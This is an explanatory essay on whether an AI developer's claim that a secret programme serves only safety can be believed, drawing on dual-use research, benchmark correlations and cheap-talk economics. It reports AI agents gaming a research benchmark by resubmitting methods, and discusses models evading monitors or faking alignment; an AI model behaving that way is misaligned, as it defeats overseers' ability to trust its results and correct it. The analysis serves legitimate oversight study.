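# Whether the public can believe an AI developer that says its secret safety programme serves only safety

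## What is being claimed when a secret programme is said to serve only safety?

AI developers are companies and laboratories that build artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each system is built around a model, a very large program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A model's capabilities are the things it can do, from writing software to finding security flaws in a bank's network. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue the goals and keep to the limits that people set for it. It is a large part of what developers call safety research, which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding them against misuse. All of this requires computing power from data centres full of expensive, specialised chips, which every team in the company wants.

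Developers publish some of their safety research and keep some of it secret. Sometimes a developer assures the public that the secret part serves only safety. Outsiders cannot inspect that work, so they have to decide how far to trust the developer's word.

Calls for more than a developer's word date back to at least 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al.) argued that developers should make verifiable claims. These are statements precise enough to be shown false, and whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and argument. The report observed that ethics principles are not binding and that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer follows them. OpenAI, whose staff helped write the report, warned in its own summary that the existing ambiguity could encourage competitors to cut corners.

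Unreleased models have made the problem harder. A developer runs these models inside the company and has not put them on the market, though it may give a few outside experts access. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this can be temporary or permanent. The public learns about a released model's capabilities around the time of release, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether internal models go through the same assessment. In November 2026, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed what OpenAI and Anthropic employees had told the news site Axios. They said that the companies' next models outdo every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some may never reach the public. Neither company had announced a general decision to hold models back. In interviews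 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about whether such models would be released. Half expected laboratories to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public release.

### One assurance, four claims

A hypothetical developer owns 100,000 AI chips. It announces that a closed team of 50 people is working only on safety, with an unreleased model. It says the team has a tenth of the company's computing power (10,000 chips) and that the details must stay secret.

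The claim that a secret programme serves only safety contains at least four smaller claims. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers handle a broad claim such as "this plant is safe" by building an assurance case, in which they split the claim into smaller ones and state the evidence for each. Brundage and colleagues drew on that practice, and it works well here.

| Part of the assurance | What would bear on it | What that would leave open |
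|---|---|---|
| Size: the programme exists, with 50 people and 10,000 chips | Payroll, purchase orders, records of who gets which chips | What the people and chips do all day |
| Content: the team does the safety work described | Research plans, experiment logs, internal papers, interviews with staff | Work that nobody wrote down or handed over |
| Exclusivity: nobody uses the staff, chips, model or results for anything else | Logs of every computing job, lists of who can reach the model, the route of each result through the company | Any use that those records do not cover |
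| Permanence: this will stay so | Contracts, binding rules, the price of breaking them | New managers, new owners, a bad financial year |

The assurance is true only if all four parts are true, so it cannot be more likely than its least likely part. The claim about size is the easiest to support, and evidence for it can make the other parts seem better supported than they are. For example, a developer could prove that 10,000 chips belong to the safety team even if the team were using half of them to work on next year's product.

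*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that developers could give outsiders about their internal models. These include the kinds of task the models do, roughly how many employees can use them and at what level of seniority, and how much of the company's internal inference (the computing used to run models, as opposed to training them) they account for. Such answers would help a good deal with size and somewhat with content, but they could not confirm exclusivity. If the invented developer answered "safety testing and AI research" to the question about tasks, it would be admitting a second use, but if it answered "safety testing", it would only be repeating the exclusivity claim.

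No document about the present can establish that a secret programme will always serve only safety. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts how OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, changed its position in May and released the whole model in November. This could happen without anyone lying, because the feared harms had not appeared and other people had built comparable models. A sincere promise about a secret programme can lapse in the same way.

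### Why "only" is the hardest word

One good example is enough to show that the team does safety work. The exclusivity claim is true only if the programme's 50 people, 10,000 chips, model and growing body of results have never served any other purpose. Examples of safety work can't prove that, however many there are, and a single counterexample would disprove it.

Suppose that an inspector may look at a random sample of the team's computing jobs, and that one job in a hundred is a diversion, meaning that it uses the programme's resources for something other than their declared purpose. The chance that a sample of *n* jobs contains no diversion is 0.99 to the power *n*. For 100 jobs that is about 37 per cent, so the inspector will quite often wrongly conclude that there is no diversion. It takes around 300 jobs to bring the chance down to 5 per cent, or around 3,000 if only one job in a thousand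 is a diversion. Sampling can therefore put a useful upper limit on the rate of diversion, but it can't show that the rate is zero, as it must be if the programme serves only safety.

Even this is generous, because it assumes that the log the inspector samples from is complete. Brundage and colleagues saw a partial answer in compute accounting, or tracking where computing power went. An auditor might notice that an organisation has more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so uncover undeclared work. But if 500 of the invented programme's 10,000 chips go to product work, that is 5 per cent of the programme's chips and only half a per cent of the company's, so an estimate of the company's total that is accurate to within 1 per cent would miss it.

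Chips can be counted, but insights, code and models can be copied at almost no cost, as the same report notes in its discussion of arms control. A member of the closed team can divert a result without using any chips by telling a colleague which training method worked or, in a sense, just by moving to another team and remembering it.

Developers also face a constant temptation to use such a model for other work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise, including AI development, brings competitive advantages too valuable to give up, so companies have strong incentives to use their most capable systems internally. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure for one such system, Claude Mythos Preview, which is an average fourfold gain in productivity among its staff. If the invented developer's unreleased model is nearly as useful, every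 team there has a reason to want to use it. This doesn't show that any team has done so for other work, but it does mean that someone has to enforce the restriction to safety work, since calling the programme a safety programme doesn't ensure it.

### Purpose, use and effect

Another difficulty is that "only for safety" can mean three things. It can describe the programme's purpose (what the developer intends it to achieve), its use (what the staff, the model and the results actually go towards) or its effect (what the work brings about, intended or not).

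Suppose the closed team is looking for a way to make the unreleased model follow instructions more reliably, because an unreliable model is dangerous. That is a safety purpose. Every experiment in the log is a safety experiment, so the claim holds for use as well. The method works, and the team publishes it. A year later it has made everybody's commercial models more dependable, the models sell better, and the revenue pays for training stronger ones. The developer was sincere throughout and "only" was still false as a description of the effect. (Researchers call work that serves a protective purpose and another one dual-use, and how much safety research is of this kind is a question in its own right.)

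A developer's honesty is therefore not enough to establish the claim in every sense. The developer knows its own purpose, and it can find out how the work is used if it keeps good records and reads them. But it can only forecast the effect, like anyone else, so even a full transcript of its executives' private conversations would not show whether the effect will serve only safety. A company might also fund safety work purely to look good to a legislature. Its purpose would then be something other than safety, though the use and effect might be entirely what the public would want.

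Real announcements tend not to specify which meaning applies, or to whom. The Decoder described Anthropic as deploying Claude Mythos Preview "exclusively for defensive cybersecurity purposes for now", through a group of partners that included Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. In a statement that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic also disclosed that its own staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development. The two statements are consistent if "exclusively" applies only to what the partners may do with the model. In that case, a reader who thought it also covered Anthropic's internal use would have formed a false belief without being told anything untrue.

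The developer's claim is best checked as a claim about use, because use involves events that leave records. But the public mostly cares about effect. If a developer makes a claim about purpose and the public takes it as a claim about effect, the developer will get more credit than it has earned, possibly without noticing.

### Two kinds of secrecy

When the invented developer says that the details "must" stay secret, it matters a great deal who decided that.

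Most company secrets are proprietary. In the United States they are usually protected as trade secrets, which the U.S. Code (2021) defines broadly enough to include methods, designs, processes and computer code. *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reduces the definition to three conditions: the information is secret, the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret. The owner can share the information with anyone it likes, normally under a nondisclosure agreement, or publish it at any time. So a developer that says it cannot show a proprietary programme to the public has chosen not to, unless a contract with a partner prevents it. Legislation can require some disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments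 of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but Charnock and colleagues complain that the law does not specify what information about those models the summaries should contain.

A company cannot classify its own research. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), only authorised officials may classify information, and only if the United States government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could do. A contractor who produces information that seems to need classifying must send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A company that says its programme is classified is therefore also telling listeners that a government agency is involved.

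The company also cannot choose who sees classified work. Under the U.S. Code (2014), the President sets access procedures that bind every department and agency, and in practice a person must have both a security clearance and a need to know the particular information. A developer willing to show everything to a sceptical professor is not allowed to if the professor lacks either.

One programme can involve both kinds of secrecy. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Participation is voluntary, and developers that join would give the government access to leading models 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation, according to *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal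 News Network, 2026). A participating developer could hold both proprietary research and classified test results about the same model. If it said "we can't discuss it", an outsider would not know which of the two was the reason.

The developer may have good reasons for secrecy. Describing how to get past a model's safeguards helps people who want to do so. If a model finds weaknesses in widely used software, they should not be published until they are fixed. Details of how a company monitors its models could help a thief or a badly aligned model avoid detection. Classification may also forbid the developer from disclosing the work. Other reasons mainly serve the developer. Figures on computing power can alert rivals to a coming training run, and Charnock and colleagues note that evidence of models working with little human oversight could attract unwelcome attention from the public and regulators.

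A developer can have both safety and self-interested reasons to withhold the same document. A log that shows an unreleased model evading its monitor is hazardous to publish, but it is also embarrassing to the company and of obvious interest to a regulator. The company may have a good reason to withhold the log, but that does not show it acted for that reason. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some researchers saw the decision as a wise precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt.

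On paper, classification has the stricter standard. The Obama administration forbade officials to classify anything in order to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The definition of a trade secret has no such list of forbidden motives, and could hardly include commercial advantage in one, given that the information has to be worth money precisely because others don't have it. (Whether officials keep to the rule is another matter.)

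### Verifying a claim and reasonably believing it

If verification means proof, nobody will be able to verify the claim that a secret programme serves only safety. Brundage and colleagues used the word more loosely. They distinguished their use from formal verification, which seeks mathematical certainty under stated assumptions, and expected most claims about AI development to be judged likely or unlikely. They compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on the technology, norms, laws and institutions around the aircraft rather than on their own inspection or the manufacturer's advertising. Passengers' trust is reasonable even though they haven't verified the aircraft's safety themselves, and the general public could have at most that kind of trust in a claim about a secret programme.

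Whether the public can believe the claim also depends on whether anyone can check it. An engineer with the job logs might be able to verify part of it directly. A cleared official would have to ask the engineer, and a newspaper reader could not verify that part at all. The reader may still have decent second-hand grounds for believing it, such as a report from an outside reviewer with access. Without such evidence, the reader has only the developer's word and their existing opinion of the developer.

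The 2020 report borrows a definition from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, in which trusting someone means judging it probable enough that they will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, to consider cooperating with them. How probable is enough, and so how strong the grounds need to be, depends on what is at stake. A journalist who writes that the invented developer "says it has a safety team" needs very little evidence. A legislature considering whether to exempt the team's 10,000 chips from a reporting rule, on the ground that they serve only safety, needs much more, especially for exclusivity and permanence, because the exemption would depend on those parts of the claim.

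## Can safety research serve only safety?

The claim that a safety programme serves only safety is hardest to live up to when it is about the programme's effects, because some safety research has also had very large effects outside safety. The best-known example is a training method behind ChatGPT.

### An alignment method that became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers to the same request is better. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. RLHF is useful when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it.

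Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI because he wanted to use it for alignment. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he wrote that the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, since people can't always predict an action's consequences, and a model might behave well only until nobody could stop it. But he thought researchers needed a working basic method before they could attempt harder ones, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

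The method also had commercial value. A model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt but doesn't always answer it. RLHF makes helpful answers more likely and embarrassing ones less likely. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

People disagree about how much of that success came from RLHF. Christiano thought training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well, and he gave more credit to the free, convenient interface and a stronger underlying model. He also expected others to adopt RLHF once it was worthwhile. He guessed that his combined work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, though he called this a wild guess.

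Oliver Habryka, replying in the comments, saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved erratically, as an example of a product without RLHF, relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Their views grew closer during the discussion. Christiano thought that ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work, by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

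All of these numbers are guesses, but neither man guessed zero. Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a reasonable defence of RLHF, but it is also a concession that the work did not serve only safety.

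### Which safety tests track capability?

RLHF could be an unusual case. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a wider pattern in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They use "safetywashing" to mean passing off capability improvements as safety advances.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capabilities score per model, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (the first principal component). This score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on it with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and minus 100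 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
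| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Refusing harmful requests that carry a computer-generated suffix | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and training compute. A developer could improve its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, so a secret programme that reported such an improvement would give outsiders little evidence of safety work.

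However, the correlations compare finished models, so they don't show what any particular research project does. A technique could make a model more truthful without improving anything else, even though capable models tend to be more truthful anyway. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as models became more capable, so a developer that wants less of it has to do something besides scaling up. The WMDP result is simpler to explain, because knowledge can serve more than one purpose. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the capability that makes a model a good tutor can also facilitate harm.

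The 2024 figures come from models such as Llama-3 and Mixtral 8x22B, which newer models have long since overtaken. Later tests suggest that the answer depends heavily on what researchers measure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes being wrong from lying, which here means stating something the model does not believe when under pressure. Across 27 models, more training compute went with greater accuracy (a correlation of 87.3 per cent) but less honesty (−59.9 per cent).

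The choice of metric can matter even within one benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels the unsafe ones. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. When they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the correlation between R-Judge scores and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 71 per cent. When they counted only how many of the safe records a model correctly passed, the correlation was 16 per cent. The second figure had been 85 per cent for their first nine models, before they extended the comparison to 20. Correlations from a couple of dozen models can evidently be fragile, which is a reason for some caution about the 2024 figures too.

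### One system for both kinds of research

Even if a result helps only safety, the system that produced it may have other uses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do safety research themselves. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

They built the agents with Claude Opus 4.8 and set five of them to work in parallel on each of ten alignment failures:

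- sycophancy
- jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination (making claims that a source does not support)
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal rather than doing what the user wants)
- concealing uncertainty

An agent read earlier research, chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent spent about 30 minutes training a small model on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

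For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety also supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

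Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, though none of these became a reported result. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

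The study does not show that the methods help only safety. The team rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on three capability tests, but a method that raised those scores would have passed. Several of the ten failures are also commercial problems, since few customers want a model that invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in an email.

The agents themselves are a bigger problem for the claim that the programme serves only safety. They propose a method, train a model, check the score and try again, and this procedure does not depend on the benchmarks being about safety. Someone who replaced the deception benchmarks with programming ones would have an automated capabilities researcher, though perhaps not as good a one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an earlier study, starts from the fact that leading models already help develop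 their successors, and examines whether they can help alignment as much. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

Suppose the invented closed team builds such a system, and someone diverts 100 of its 10,000 chips to capabilities research. At half an hour per training run, 100 chips can do 4,800 runs a day, so they could match all 1,601 attempts in the Anthropic study in about eight hours. The staff, the model and most of the software would be the same as for the safety work. To detect the diversion, an inspector reading the job log would have to notice which benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

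### How a closed programme drifts

The claim about use looks more achievable, because a developer can at least try to control who uses the team's work, but it first has to decide what counts as another use. Chen and colleagues had one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on the alignment of an early version of another, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the score on their alignment measure had reached 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. If the invented team did the same for its company's next product, it would be improving something the company sells. It would also be doing what most people want from a safety team, since a method that never reaches a deployed model protects very few people. A developer that claims exclusivity should therefore say whether the claim covers the use of results in products.

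Other uses are harder to defend. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) predicts that the first company to build AGI will try to keep it secret for months because it fears public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. Only a few teams, the company's leaders and some officials would know what the system could do, and a few dozen people would be responsible for its alignment.

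He expects many others to ask this small group for help. The military would want help winning the next war, and the legal team would want help with lawsuits. The security team would want to monitor the network and identify employees who might be leaking, and the communications team would want to defeat the company's critics. The group would have to decide which uses to allow and whether to keep track of them at all.

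Such requests can change a programme's purpose without anyone deciding to change it. In the invented programme, the security team might borrow the model to look for weaknesses in the company's network, which is arguably safety work because it makes the model harder to steal. Using the model to look for leakers is a small step further, and by the time the lawyers ask to use it, other departments already do. Five such requests at 100 chips each would take up 500 of the programme's chips.

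Kokotajlo also worries about sincere error. He thinks the most likely outcome is that a group believes its system is aligned when it isn't, partly because its members would want to think they had not taken huge risks, and partly because the system might be pretending to be aligned. The developer could then be telling the truth about both the programme's purpose and its use, and still cause a catastrophe. He proposes that the company publish internal capability scores and its argument that the system is safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models. He had previously opposed this much openness because he thought it would intensify competition, but he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard anyway.

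Some commenters disagreed. One argued that American companies probably know less about each other's work than the Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project, so disclosure could speed rivals up a good deal by showing them which research directions work. The same commenter also worried about misuse, since companies had been unwilling to share models without safeguards even with academics. They later accepted that close monitoring could work well. Another commenter thought openness would not prevent a concentration of power, because whoever chose the system's goals, whether the developer or the President, would still end up in control.

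Kokotajlo's argument is a forecast, and he says he is not confident in it. The part about requests seems the strongest, because it requires only a useful system and colleagues with problems to solve. His prediction that the group will be wrong about alignment depends on much more contested views about how advanced AI will behave.

### The case for "mainly safety"

Safety research still differs from capabilities research. Making models more capable does not automatically make them resist jailbreaks or remove their dangerous knowledge, and removing that knowledge deliberately makes a model less capable in one area. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. Christiano also argues that because safety researchers are a small share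 of the field and are not trying to speed it up, their accidental contribution to capabilities should usually be a small part of the total.

These points support the claim that a programme serves mainly safety, and that claim is also easier to check. Suppose an inspector samples 300 of the invented team's computing jobs and finds 15 diversions. This disproves the claim that the programme serves only safety. But if the log is complete and the inspector can recognise a diversion, the true rate is probably between about 3 and 8 per cent, so the developer could fairly say that at least 90 per cent of the jobs were safety work.

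A developer that says its programme is mainly about safety would still have to say what "mainly" measures. Most of a programme's jobs, chips and working hours can go to safety while one of its results advances capabilities more than all the others advance safety. Critics of RLHF believe something like this happened at OpenAI. Such effects are hard to estimate even in hindsight. After ChatGPT's release, Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much it had sped up AI development still differed by weeks.

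## How much should an assurance nobody can check change a listener's mind?

A developer that keeps its closed programme strictly to safety work still has to persuade outsiders that it does, and often it can offer them only a statement. Economists have studied this kind of position for decades. In their terms, the public is the principal, who depends on another's conduct, and the developer is the agent, who knows more about that conduct and may want something different.

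### The public as principal

The basic difficulty is hidden action, which Holmstrom (1979) analysed in *Moral hazard and observability*. In one of his examples, a repairman's care and luck both affect how long a machine runs, but the owner sees only when it breaks down. If she pays him by running time, a careful repairman earns less when he is unlucky. Making his pay depend less on running time reduces that risk, but it also weakens his reason to be careful. With the numbers Holmstrom chose, the best contract based on running time gets half the effort the owner could require if she could watch him work.

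The public has even less evidence, because people at least notice when a machine breaks. If the hypothetical developer moves 500 of the closed team's 10,000 chips to product work, the effect may never be visible, or may appear years later and have many other possible causes.

Holmstrom's natural remedy was monitoring, and he proved that in his model any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. That is a good argument for accepting partial evidence. A job log with gaps can't show that the programme serves only safety, but the public would be foolish to refuse it for that reason.

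But rewarding partial evidence can backfire. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered agents who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying factory workers by the piece encourages them to make more pieces and neglect the machines, because maintenance takes time and earns them nothing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. The damage can be bad enough that an employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even when it can measure output well.

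Legislators and journalists can see how many safety papers a developer publishes and how many people it says work on safety, but they can't see a manager turning down the product team's request to borrow the unreleased model. If they give credit only for papers and headcount, the developer has a reason to put its effort into those, and it gets no credit for what it gives up by refusing such requests.

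The model fits badly in one important respect, because the public never signed a contract with the developer. Holmstrom's principal decides how to pay the agent, and the agent accepts because the terms are at least as good as the alternatives. The public can't set a developer's pay or dismiss its managers, and its members don't agree on what they want. They can respond to what they learn only indirectly, such as by voting or buying from someone else. So information about the developer's conduct helps the public only as far as the public can act on it. As in Holmstrom's model, though, the developer knows more about its own conduct than the public does, and a developer that won't open its programme to monitoring will usually offer assurances instead.

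### Why some talk is informative

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) defines cheap talk as claims that listeners can't verify, that don't bind the speaker and that have no direct downside for the speaker. A developer's bare assurance about a secret programme fits this definition, at least until there is a penalty for lying.

A claim that nobody can check can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company, Rayco, that has to give Sally either a demanding job, which suits able people, or an undemanding one, which suits the less able. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will tell the truth about her ability, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is able even when she isn't, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

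Many relationships fall between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what happens in these cases in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Kono and Kandori (2021) showed in a published correction that some statements in the proof were wrong but the theorem was right. The simplest version has one informed speaker and one listener, and Jiang (2025) goes through it step by step in *Module 4* of a course at Duke University.

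Let *m* be the share of the closed programme's work that is safety work. The developer knows *m*, while the public considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After hearing the developer, the public chooses a level of trust, *y*. The public wants *y* to equal *m*, so its loss is (*y* − *m*)². The developer wants a bit more trust than it deserves, so its loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. Both sides know *b*.

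The public can't rely on exact reports in this situation. If the public believed them, a developer with *m* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.05 would report 0.65. If the public learned to subtract 0.05, the developer would report 0.70, and so on.

Vague reports can be credible because they leave the developer with only a few, widely spaced levels of trust to choose from, and the next level up may be higher than it wants. Suppose the possible reports divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, and the public responds to each report by setting *y* at the middle of its interval. A developer whose *m* lies exactly on a boundary must find the reports on either side equally attractive, since otherwise some developers near the boundary would misreport. This developer wants *y* to be *b* above the boundary, so the upper midpoint must be 2*b* further from the boundary than the lower one. Each interval is therefore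 4*b* longer than the one below it.

If there are *N* intervals and the shortest has length *w*, their lengths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1 and *w* must be positive, so the maximum number of distinct reports is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

| Bias *b* | Most reports that can survive | What the most favourable one conveys | Fall in the public's expected loss, compared with hearing nothing |
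|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | More than 74% is safety work | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | More than 47% is safety work | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | More than 30% is safety work | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | More than 10% is safety work | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nothing | 0% |

Once *b* reaches a quarter, the developer cannot credibly make even two distinct reports, so its words convey nothing. The exclusivity claim is not credible even at the top of the table. The intervals get longer towards the favourable end, so the most favourable report is always the vaguest. A developer with a bias of only 0.01 can credibly say that more than about three-quarters of the work is safety work, but not that all of it is.

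In this version of the model, both the developer and the listener do better on average when the developer's reports are more informative, so even a biased developer has some reason to want outsiders to be able to check what it says.

### Wanting to be believed whatever the truth

A developer in Crawford and Sobel's model exaggerates only moderately. If a fifth of the work is safety work and the bias is 0.05, it wants the public to think a quarter is, and would dislike being trusted completely. A real developer, however, would probably like the public to believe that its programme serves only safety whether or not that is true, because the belief brings goodwill and perhaps lighter regulation. Sally is in the same position when she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability.

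Suppose a developer can say either "only safety" or "mainly safety", and "only safety" earns more trust. Then every developer will say "only safety", including those that divert chips to other work. The public can't use the phrase to tell them apart, so it has no reason to give the phrase more trust in the first place. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, states the general result. If the speaker always wants the listener to take one of two actions rather than the other, every equilibrium is uninformative. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither side could improve on by changing its own part alone.)

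Comparisons can be an exception. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so he has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the truth raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, if the invented developer had two closed programmes and a regulator would exempt only one from reporting, the developer might credibly say which was closer to pure safety work. The regulator still wouldn't know whether either programme served only safety. The comparison might also stop being credible if the developer cared even slightly which programme got the exemption, since Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria survive small preferences.

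Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd to describe people who share a language as always ignoring cheap talk, even from a speaker with no reason to lie, although theory allows it. In their account, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" When a developer says its secret programme serves only safety, the answer is much the same whether the claim is true or false.

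### Investors are listening too

The developer's incentives are less one-sided if investors hear the same statement. The public wants to hear about safety, but investors may be disappointed to learn that a tenth of the company's chips will never contribute to a product.

Farrell and Gibbons showed that speaking to two audiences at once can make a speaker honest even if it would lie to either of them in private, an effect they call mutual discipline. Suppose a developer whose programme serves only safety gains 5 if the public believes so, but would gain only 2 if investors thought the programme was also producing capabilities. Speaking to both at once, it does better by telling the truth. A developer whose programme does also produce capabilities would gain 3 if the public believed it served only safety, but gains 4 if investors know about the capabilities, so it tells the truth as well. In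 private, either developer would have told the public that the programme served only safety and promised investors new capabilities.

This works only because the gains differ between the two developers. If the public's belief were worth 5 to both and the investors' belief 4, both would claim exclusivity and the public would learn nothing. Mutual discipline therefore requires a difference between them, such as investors' enthusiasm being worth more to a developer that has new capabilities to sell. That is plausible, since investors will eventually expect a product, but it is an assumption about the company's finances that outsiders can't easily check.

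Both audiences also have to hear the same thing. But a company can brief its investors under a nondisclosure agreement, or choose words that please everyone, such as "our safety research makes our models better". I expect such wording is fairly easy to find.

A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less frank if its subject will read it. A developer might admit to a regulator in private that some of the closed team had drifted into product work, but deny it in front of reporters. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* reports clear evidence from a laboratory experiment that adding an audience changes what a speaker tells a listener.

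### What the assurance is worth in numbers

In practice, a few honest developers may stay silent on their lawyers' advice, and slightly more of those diverting their programme to other uses may do so because they dislike lying or fear a leak. Suppose that 95 per cent of developers whose programme serves only safety would give the assurance, as would 90 per cent of diverting ones, and that an outsider is initially 70 per cent confident that the invented programme serves only safety.

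Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the outsider's new belief:

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.665 / 0.935 ≈ 71 per cent

Among 1,000 developers, 700 would have an exclusive programme and 300 would not. The assurance would come from 665 of the 700 and 270 of the 300. Of the 935 developers that gave it, 71 per cent would be telling the truth, barely more than the 70 per cent the outsider started with.

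The weight of the assurance depends on the ratio between the two rates, which here is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Multiplying the starting odds (70 to 30) by this ratio gives the new odds. Repeating the assurance doesn't add to its weight, because a developer that has given it once will generally give it again, whether or not it is true.

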